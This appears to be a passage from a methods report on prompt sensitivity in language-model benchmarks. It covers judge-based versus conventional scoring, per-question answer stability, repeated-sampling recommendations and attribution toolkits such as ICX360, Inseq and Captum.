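A model can also appear sensitive because the scoring program marks a correct answer wrong when its form changes. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. They compared conventional scoring with scoring by a language model, which judged whether each response meant the same as the correct answer.

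On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy under conventional scoring ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. Rankings of the four open models also became much more consistent, and the average correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. The paper gives the range of Gemma's accuracy with the judge as 17 points. The correct figure is probably 1.7, because 12 values with a range of 17 points must have a standard deviation of at least 3.5 points.

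Better conventional scoring had much the same effect. On a set of maths problems where the scoring program could recognise equivalent expressions, rankings correlated at 0.96 with either method.

Whether the original sensitivity was an artefact depends on what one wants to measure. For the multiple-choice questions, conventional scoring compared the probabilities of the answer options instead of using the model's written answer. If the model would normally begin with "The answer is", the options may all be far less probable than the top token, and a change in their order isn't a flip of the top token. But some systems choose an option by comparing these probabilities, and for them the sensitivity is real.

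Hua and colleagues' own data also show that a model's answers to individual questions can change even when its overall accuracy is stable. People checked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were all right or all wrong. The figure was 86% for Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, where its overall accuracy hardly changed, and only 52% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions.

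Hua and colleagues cite these figures as evidence that templates have minimal impact, but more than a quarter of the questions changed between right and wrong at least once, which is not minimal for someone who depends on individual answers. A question counts as unstable if just one of 12 templates gives a different result, so this fraction is not the flip rate for a single edit. Numerical noise could also account for some of the changes.

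To separate the effect of the prompt from random variation, researchers need to run each version more than once. According to *PromptResponse* (2026), the Prompt Stability Score that Barrie and colleagues proposed in 2025 measures how consistent a model's labels are when the same prompt runs again and when a similar prompt replaces it. This is similar to checking whether human coders agree with themselves and with each other. *PromptResponse* also describes PromptSET, a 2025 benchmark for predicting which rewordings of a question a model will answer correctly. Existing methods did poorly on it, so researchers still need to run the rewordings.

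*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) recommends running each input 4, 8 or 16 times and reporting how the score changes with the number of samples, together with the variance or interquartile range. It also asks researchers to state the decoding settings, because models can change rank when sampling replaces greedy decoding. Finally, it asks them to publish the individual outputs where possible. Other researchers can use these outputs to calculate flip rates, medians or a worst case over fewer edits.

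### Software for producing the report

Existing toolkits can fill in some of these fields. Wei, Luss and colleagues (2025) describe *ICX360*, an open-source Python toolkit from IBM with three methods:

- MExGen gives the most influential deletions.
- CELL rewrites parts of a prompt until the response changes in a chosen way, for example until it contradicts the original response. It comes closest to finding a smallest flipping set, although it replaces words instead of deleting them.
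- Token Highlighter scores each token by the gradient norm of the response's log-likelihood.

MExGen and CELL can work with models that return only text, while Token Highlighter needs access to the model's gradients. ICX360 also includes a deletion-based faithfulness test. Its listed components don't calculate logit margins, search for the smallest embedding change or measure repeatability, so a full report needs extra code for them.

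ICX360 explains whole responses by default, which can hide a change in one token. When probabilities are available, Monteiro Paes and colleagues average the log-probability over all the tokens in the original response. If a deletion lowers one token's log-probability by 2 and leaves the other 19 unchanged, the average falls by only 0.1. Setting the target response to just the token being studied avoids this averaging.

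Inseq and Captum are older toolkits that also support language models. According to Wei and colleagues' comparison, both need more access to the model than a text-only service provides. Inseq offers contrastive explanations, which are suited to comparing a top token with its runner-up. Captum offers several methods, including integrated gradients and Shapley values.

The comparison table in the ICX360 paper understates what some other toolkits can do. It marks Captum as unable to explain a full response, but according to the paper's text, Captum scores the log-probability of the entire output. The table gives ContextCite the same mark, although ContextCite can explain a whole statement. The toolkits' current documentation is worth checking before choosing between them.
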